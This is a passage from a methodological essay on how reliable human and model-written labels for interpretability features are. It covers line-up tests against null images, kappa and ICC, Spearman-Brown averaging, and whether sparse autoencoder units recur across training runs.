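This calculation assumes that every unit is either meaningful or not, which fits poorly with a unit that responds to both cat faces and cars. It also assumes that readers label meaningless units in the trained network as often as they label null images. They might label them more often, because a trained network's photographs look more alike. If they label 65% of the meaningless units, then only half of all units are meaningful, and the meaningful units receive 59% of the labels.

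The 95% may also be too high, because researchers tend to be sure about units that are easy to name, and readers may label fewer of the other meaningful ones. If readers actually label 85% of all meaningful units, the estimate of m rises to 83%.

Sampling error adds more uncertainty. If the 80% and the 55% each come from 100 images, m could plausibly be between about 41% and 84%, even if the 95% is exactly right. A useful estimate requires several hundred images of each kind.

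A label for a meaningful unit can still be wrong. If readers label a unit that responds to fur as "dog", the unit still counts among the 594. The 74% is therefore an upper limit on the share of correct labels.

Readers' confidence ratings can help a researcher identify the more trustworthy labels. Suppose readers give their highest rating to 40% of 1,000 real images but only 5% of null images. Even if none of the real units were meaningful, about 50 of their images would get that rating, so at most about 50 of the 400 top-rated labels are likely to belong to meaningless units. The researcher can keep the top-rated labels and treat the rest as guesses.

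### One real image among 19 nulls

The estimate of m describes a whole collection of units. To test a single feature image, a researcher can use a method that statisticians developed for graphs.

Statisticians have long worried about reading too much into pictures. In 1954 Scott and colleagues tested whether a theory of galaxy clustering would produce a realistic sky. They had an artificial photographic plate of about 2,700 galaxies drawn by hand, using printed tables of random numbers, and compared it with a real one. A 1976 book on industrial experiments included 40 pages of graphs of random data so that readers could learn what chance looks like.

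Buja, Cook and colleagues (2009), in *Statistical Inference for Exploratory Data Analysis and Model Diagnostics*, turned this habit into two formal procedures. In the first, named after the Rorschach test, the viewer says what they see in a series of null graphs and learns how much apparent structure chance can produce. In the second, named the line-up after the police procedure, the researcher hides the real graph among null graphs, and a viewer who has not seen it before tries to pick it out.

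With 19 null graphs, a viewer who can't tell the difference has a 1 in 20 chance of picking the real one. A correct choice is therefore significant at the usual 5% level. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the same rule for numerical scores:

p = (1 + number of nulls that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

B is the number of nulls. With 19 of them, the smallest possible value of p is 1/20.

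The line-up suits feature images because the viewer doesn't have to decide in advance what to look for. An ordinary statistical test requires the researcher to name the pattern before seeing the data, and is misleading if it is designed around a pattern they have already noticed. Buja and colleagues avoid this problem by having the viewer judge null graphs the same way as the real one. Any pattern a viewer might find striking, including one nobody thought of, then has the same chance to appear among the nulls.

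*Prospects for interactive and dynamic graphics*, a paper on data in animal science, describes how to run a line-up. The researcher removes the context, shows the graphs to several viewers and asks which graph looks most different. Wickham, Cook and colleagues recommend both procedures in *Graphical inference for infovis* as protection against apophenia, the tendency to see patterns in random noise.

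For a unit in an image network, the researcher could hide its grid of photographs among 19 grids from units in an untrained network, all in the same format. Adding viewers helps less than it would if their choices were independent, because people tend to find the same things striking. If five viewers chose independently and at random, the chance that all five would pick the real grid would be 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million. If all five would always make the same choice from the same line-up, the chance would still be 5%. Giving each viewer a different set of 19 nulls would lower that to about 1%, because the real grid would have to be the most striking of 96.

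Testing many units raises the same multiple-comparisons problem as the salmon study. If a researcher runs a line-up for each of 1,000 meaningless units, with one viewer per line-up, about 50 units will pass by chance.

A viewer may also pick the real grid for a trivial reason, such as its brightness, so it helps to ask afterwards what stood out. Even a good reason doesn't confirm a particular label. To test the label "dog snouts", the researcher could make all 19 null grids from random photographs of dogs. If viewers can still find the unit's grid, the unit responds to something more specific than dogs in general. If they also say they chose it for the snouts, the label has passed a fairly demanding test.

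## Measuring whether readings agree and repeat

A unit's grid can stand out in a line-up even when one reader labels it "dog snouts" and another labels it "fur". The same reader might write something different a month later, or after seeing nine other photographs. These failures have different causes, so researchers need to test for them separately.

| What the researcher changes | What stays the same | What a different label suggests |
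|---|---|---|
| only the date | reader, images, unit | the reader was partly guessing |
| the reader | images, unit | the images allow several readings |
| the draw of images | reader, unit | the label depends on which photographs turned up |
| the labelling model | images, unit | the label reflects one model's habits |
| the SAE, by training it again | the network under study | the unit may owe its existence to one training run |

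To test whether people repeat their labels, a researcher can wait a few weeks, give each set of images a new code, shuffle the sets and ask for labels again. Otherwise readers may remember what they wrote. The test is easy to repeat with a model, but matching labels can mean little. Liu and colleagues, for example, set their model's temperature to 0, which removes most of the randomness from its answers, so it may repeat a label that was only a guess. Shuffling the photographs within the prompt is a better test, since their order has nothing to do with the unit.

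### The same units scored again

The most thorough test of automated scores so far used language models. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Sinie van der Ben and three colleagues scored labels for SAE units from Pythia-160M and the much larger Apertus-8B, using simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. For purity, a scoring model rates how clearly each passage expresses the label. The score is high if the passages that express it also activate the unit most strongly.

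The team aimed for about 250 units per test and changed one part of the procedure at a time. They took passages from four collections: the Pile and C4 (both general web text), Wikipedia, and computer code. For each unit, they randomly drew ten passages from the 100 that activated it most, and did this five times. They had the models Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini write labels from identical passages. They also reworded each label three times without changing its meaning.

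The table gives the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is here the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between units. The first number in each cell is for Pythia and the second is for Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
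| Labelling model | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Van der Ben and colleagues call anything below 0.5 poor, and every result for random draws is well below that. These low values matter most to a researcher who wants to pick out the best-labelled units. The ten units with the highest simulation scores in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as little as two random lists of ten from the 239 Pythia units, which would share 0.4 units on average.

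Part of the problem may be how the team drew the passages. The average simulation score for Pythia was 0.52 in one draw and −0.12 in another. If passages were drawn independently for each unit, averages over 239 units should differ by only a few hundredths. Apertus showed almost the same pattern, averaging 0.46 and −0.13 in the same two draws. Each draw therefore seems to have affected all units alike, perhaps because a shared random seed picked passages of the same ranks for every unit.

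A shift of this kind lowers the ICC and can push it below zero. But removing it would raise the simulation ICCs only to about 0.12 for Pythia and 0.04 for Apertus, based on a calculation from the published averages and spreads.

The tests were also short. Detection used at most ten passages that activated the unit and ten that didn't, so one misjudged passage changed a score by 0.05. Within a single draw, the standard deviation of the detection scores was also about 0.05, so units typically differed by no more than the effect of one mistake.

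The fuzzing results are harder to interpret. A good score should not change when a label is reworded, but fuzzing had ICCs of only about 0.25. Paulo and colleagues had found that fuzzing matched people's ratings better than simulation or detection did. In the newer study, however, average fuzzing scores were only 0.51 to 0.57, where 0.5 is chance, so the low reliability may not apply to better versions of the test.

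Van der Ben and colleagues then compared these sources of variation with the difference between three types of SAE. The type of SAE accounted for at most 3% of the variation in seven of eight comparisons, and for 15% in the other. The paper's main text gives somewhat different percentages but reaches the same conclusion. The shift from a particular draw might cancel out when two SAEs are scored with the same draw, but it could look like a difference between SAEs when two papers use different draws.

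Differences between collections need more care, because some are real. One Pythia unit responded to names of bacteria in the Pile and to descriptions of computer viruses in code. Both labels seem right, and together they suggest a broader feature, such as "virus" or "infection". A unit may also respond rarely in Wikipedia because its feature is rare there. But scores agreed poorly even between the Pile and C4, which contain similar text, so real differences can't explain all of the disagreement.

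### Comparing labels written in free text

Scores are numbers, so researchers can compare them directly, but labels are harder to compare. If four readers describe the same unit as "dog snouts", "animal noses", "puppies" and "brown fur", whether they agree depends on how the researcher compares the descriptions.

One way to measure agreement is to sort the labels into categories and calculate kappa. If the categories are body parts, whole animals and textures, the first two readers agree and the others don't, but all four might agree if there is a single category for animals. Broad categories can therefore hide the disagreements that matter, such as the one between "dog" and "fur". The people sorting the labels can also disagree. When Liu and colleagues had two researchers sort explanations into three kinds, the researchers agreed on 70% of them, with a kappa of 0.58.

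Another way to measure agreement is to give a new person two readers' labels for the same ten units, with each set shuffled, and ask them to pair the labels. This needs no categories, but it has the same weakness as matching labels to images. If the other nine units respond to buildings and vehicles, the person will pair "puppies" with "brown fur" even though the readers disagreed.

The easiest way to measure whether labels agree is to have a program compare their text, as Colin and colleagues did. The program turns each label into a list of numbers and calculates the cosine between the lists. The main difficulty is that unrelated labels can also score high. For one Apertus unit, the four collections led to labels about headings, physical properties of objects, attributed beliefs, and assembly code, yet the labels' average similarity was 0.836.

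| Labels compared | Average similarity, Pythia | Average similarity, Apertus |
|---|---|---|
| From different collections | 0.840 | 0.824 |
| From different labelling models | 0.853 | 0.841 |
| From different draws | 0.892 | 0.878 |
| Reworded, with the same meaning | 0.942 | 0.949 |

With this program, the useful part of the scale may run only from about 0.84 for unrelated labels to 0.95 for labels that mean the same thing. The two labelling models saw identical passages, but their labels score near the bottom of that range, though differences in style may also lower the score. A researcher can measure the bottom of the range by comparing labels from different units, then report how far labels for the same unit exceed that level.

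Van der Ben and colleagues describe the label similarities as high in all four cases but warn that similar labels can still have unstable scores. Their best evidence is a Pythia unit that received nearly the same label in all five draws, roughly "algebraic equations and variable assignments", while its simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Since the label hardly changed, the variation in scores probably came from the passages used to test it.

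A better comparison uses what the labels predict. The researcher applies each reader's label to the same 100 new photographs, records which ones fit, and calculates kappa between the two selections. "Puppies" and "young dogs" would count as the same label. The photographs must include some that distinguish between likely rival labels, such as "dog" and "fur".

### Two checks with human raters

Liu and colleagues asked two researchers with experience of SAEs to rate the plausibility of 40 explanations that the team's AI system had written. Each explanation connected what activates a unit to what the unit makes a language model more likely to output. One unit, for instance, responded to words about tourism and promoted the names of destinations such as Malibu. The researchers rated each explanation from 1 to 5 without seeing the system's own scores or each other's ratings. When a rating of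 4 or 5 counted as a pass, they agreed on 37 explanations (92.5%), with a kappa of 0.83.

The choice of units helped produce that kappa. The team deliberately included units with low, middle and high scores, so the two researchers had clear differences to notice. The published figures imply they would have agreed on about 57% of units by chance. If nearly all the explanations had been good, and each researcher had passed 95% of them, chance agreement would have been 90.5%. The same 37 matching verdicts would then give a kappa of only about 0.21.

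With only 40 units, the true kappa could plausibly be as low as about 0.64. The result is still good evidence that experienced people can agree on whether an explanation is plausible, but it isn't evidence that they would have written the same explanation themselves, which is harder.

The second check went much worse. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that answers questions about the parts of a network, such as which filters respond to dogs. Nine people rated its answers from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, including correctness and usefulness. For a network that generates faces, pairs of raters gave the same rating 32.1% of the time, the average kappa was −0.02, and the average ICC was 0.07. But 78.4% of the paired ratings were within one point of each other. The results for an image classifier were similar.

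Chouman and colleagues argue that this is strong practical agreement and that kappa is low because some raters were stricter than others. Experts did give lower ratings than beginners, by an average of 0.4 points for one network and 0.65 for the other.

To test the argument, we need to know how often random ratings would be within one point. The average rating was 4.0, and the published figures imply that exact matches would occur about 33.6% of the time by chance. Suppose that 30% of ratings are 5, 45% are 4, 20% are 3 and 5% are 2, which fits both facts. Two people who drew ratings at random from this distribution would match exactly with probability

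0.30² + 0.45² + 0.20² + 0.05² = 0.335

and would be within one point with probability

0.335 + 2 × (0.30 × 0.45 + 0.45 × 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.05) = 0.805

The real raters did slightly worse than this on both counts. Another distribution with nearly the same average gives 78% agreement within one point, almost exactly the observed figure. The observed figure is therefore no evidence of real agreement, since raters would get about the same result by chance on a five-point scale when most ratings are 4 or 5.

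Experts do rate more strictly than beginners, but the difference is too small to explain the low ICC. The ratings in the distribution above have a variance of 0.7. Beginners, intermediates and experts gave the first system average ratings of 4.17, 4.11 and 3.76. The variance of these averages is about 0.05, or about 7% of the variance of the ratings. Removing it would leave the ICC at about 0.07.

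Chouman and colleagues also cite Kendall's W, which measures whether people rank things in the same order, regardless of how strictly they rate them. W was 0.26 for one network and 0.08 for the other, whereas nine people ranking at random would average 1/9, or about 0.11. W compares how people ranked the seven qualities, so it can't show whether they agreed on which answers were good.

The raters may have been careful, however, and the system's answers may have differed too little in quality, as the patients in one inkblot study differed too little in their use of shading. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, reports a clearer case of this problem. On one scale, two sets of ratings matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point, yet kappa was −0.11 because nearly every rating was the same. Kappa was between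 0.85 and 0.91 where the scored items varied more. Low variation is a weaker explanation for the study by Chouman and colleagues, where the raters matched exactly only 32% of the time.

### How many readers to average

Readers who agree only moderately can still give a reliable average, because some of their errors cancel out. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how much averaging helps:

r_k = k × r₁ / [1 + (k − 1) × r₁]

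Here r₁ is the reliability of one reader's ratings and r_k is the reliability of the average of k readers. If one reader has a reliability of 0.4, five readers have

(5 × 0.4) / (1 + 4 × 0.4) = 2 / 2.6 ≈ 0.77

Averaging more raters improves reliability only slowly when r₁ is close to zero. For comprehensibility, one of the seven qualities that Chouman and colleagues measured, a single rater had an ICC of 0.046, and the average of nine had only 0.30. By the formula, reaching 0.75 would take more than 60 raters.

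Draws of images or passages work the same way. Detection for Pythia had an ICC of 0.18 across draws, so averaging five draws should give about 0.52 and averaging 14 should give about 0.75. That is a fairly cheap improvement when a model does the scoring. (The formula applies to numbers. Nobody can average "dog" and "fur", but a researcher can average confidence ratings or record the share of readers who gave each kind of label.)

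Reliability also limits validity, though for the inkblot scores the limit was far above the actual validity. To see where the limit comes from, suppose each observed score is the sum of a stable part, which would stay the same if the researcher repeated the measurement, and random error. The reliability is the stable part's share of the variance. The error can't help to predict anything, so the correlation between two measures X and Y is

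r(observed X, observed Y) = r(stable X, stable Y) × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

The observed correlation between X and Y can't exceed the square root of X's reliability, even if their stable parts correlate perfectly and Y contains no error. For the reader with a reliability of 0.4, the limit is about 0.63, and for the average of five readers it is about 0.88. A single-draw detection score for Pythia could correlate at most about 0.42 with any other measure of label quality.

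The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that readers make independent errors. A mistake all readers share, like the clinicians' belief about odd eyes, counts as part of the stable score, so adding readers raises reliability without correcting the mistake.

### Training the sparse autoencoder again

Everything so far assumes a fixed set of units. But an SAE starts from random weights, so another training run may divide the same network's activations into different units. A reader's label for unit 2,782 may then be accurate and reliable but describe something that other runs don't produce.

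Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how often units recur when an SAE trains on less data. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and compared them with an SAE trained on 500 million. They paired the units one to one with an algorithm that maximizes total similarity, matching separately for the encoder and the decoder.

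A unit had a counterpart if both pairings gave it the same partner. It counted as recovered only if the two units' encoder directions and decoder directions also both had cosines above 0.7. These are the results for two types of SAE trained on the language model Gemma-2-2B:

| Training data | BatchTopK: has a counterpart | BatchTopK: recovered | ReLU: has a counterpart | ReLU: recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
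| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 76% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 83% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 85% | 47% |

By 25 or 50 million tokens, the smaller runs usually preserved the language model's predictions almost as well as the largest one, and their automated labels sometimes scored higher. A researcher who looked only at those measures would not have noticed that most of the units were different.

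A feature with a counterpart in another SAE has recurred only in a weak sense, because the two may have different labels. In one example with a middling cosine similarity, the label in the smaller SAE was about medical topics such as cancer, while its counterpart's label was about mathematical expressions and code. In another example, with a cosine similarity above 0.8, both labels were about comparative adjectives. Ghosh and colleagues chose only one example for each level of similarity, so the examples can't show how often labels change.

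These runs may also have been more alike than ordinary retraining runs. In two of the three published examples, the matched units had the same index number in both SAEs, which is very unlikely among thousands of units unless the runs started from the same random weights. But the runs also used different amounts of data. For both reasons, the percentages don't measure how often units recur when only the starting weights change.

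Ghosh and colleagues cite work by Paulo and Belrose, who found that SAEs trained on the same data from different starting weights learn substantially different features. Lan and colleagues found that the features nevertheless cover similar spaces, even between language models. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that both results can hold because the units that change between runs contribute little to rebuilding the activations and fall into groups that together cover much the same space each time.

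An SAE might have one unit for dogs and another for grass. After retraining, it might instead have one for dogs on grass and one for dogs without grass. Both pairs can carry the same information, but the old label "dog" fits neither new unit. On this account, the runs differ because there are several equally good descriptions, not because of noise. Researchers could still reasonably claim that the network represents dogs and grass, but they would need more evidence to claim that "dog on grass" is a natural part of the network.

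### What a study should report

To separate the effects of readers and images, a study can have at least two readers label the same units twice from one set of images and once from another. The researcher then compares the labels in pairs. Here are some invented kappas:

| | Same images | New draw of images |
|---|---|---|
| Same reader | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Different readers | 0.70 | 0.42 |

In this example, changing the images reduces agreement more than changing the reader does, so the next study should add photographs per unit before adding readers. A single average of all the comparisons would not show this difference.

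Van der Ben and colleagues propose a minimum checklist for automated scores: the collection's name, size and subject matter; how many examples the study used and how it chose them; the number of draws; the labelling model's name and version; and at least one measure of stability. They suggest treating results cautiously if the ICC is below 0.5, or if the lists of best units from two runs overlap less than twice as much as chance would predict. The checklist leaves out the scoring model, which the team kept fixed, and it was not designed for human readers. A fuller report on feature images would include:

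- how many units the study labelled, how it chose them, and how often readers answered "no clear reading";
- how many readers took part, what they knew, and whether they wrote labels or judged existing ones;
- the number of photographs in each draw, and the exact versions, prompts and settings of the labelling and scoring models;
- separate results for repeated readings, different readers, new images and different labelling models, each with a margin of error;
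- the full table of ratings or categories behind each kappa, so that others can calculate the agreement expected by chance;
- how the researchers compared free-text labels, with the same measure applied to labels from different units;
- how well readers agreed on null images;
- for SAE units, how many training runs the study compared, what changed between them, and how many of the labelled units recurred at a stated level of similarity;
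- how well the labels predicted each unit's response to new photographs, reported separately from agreement.
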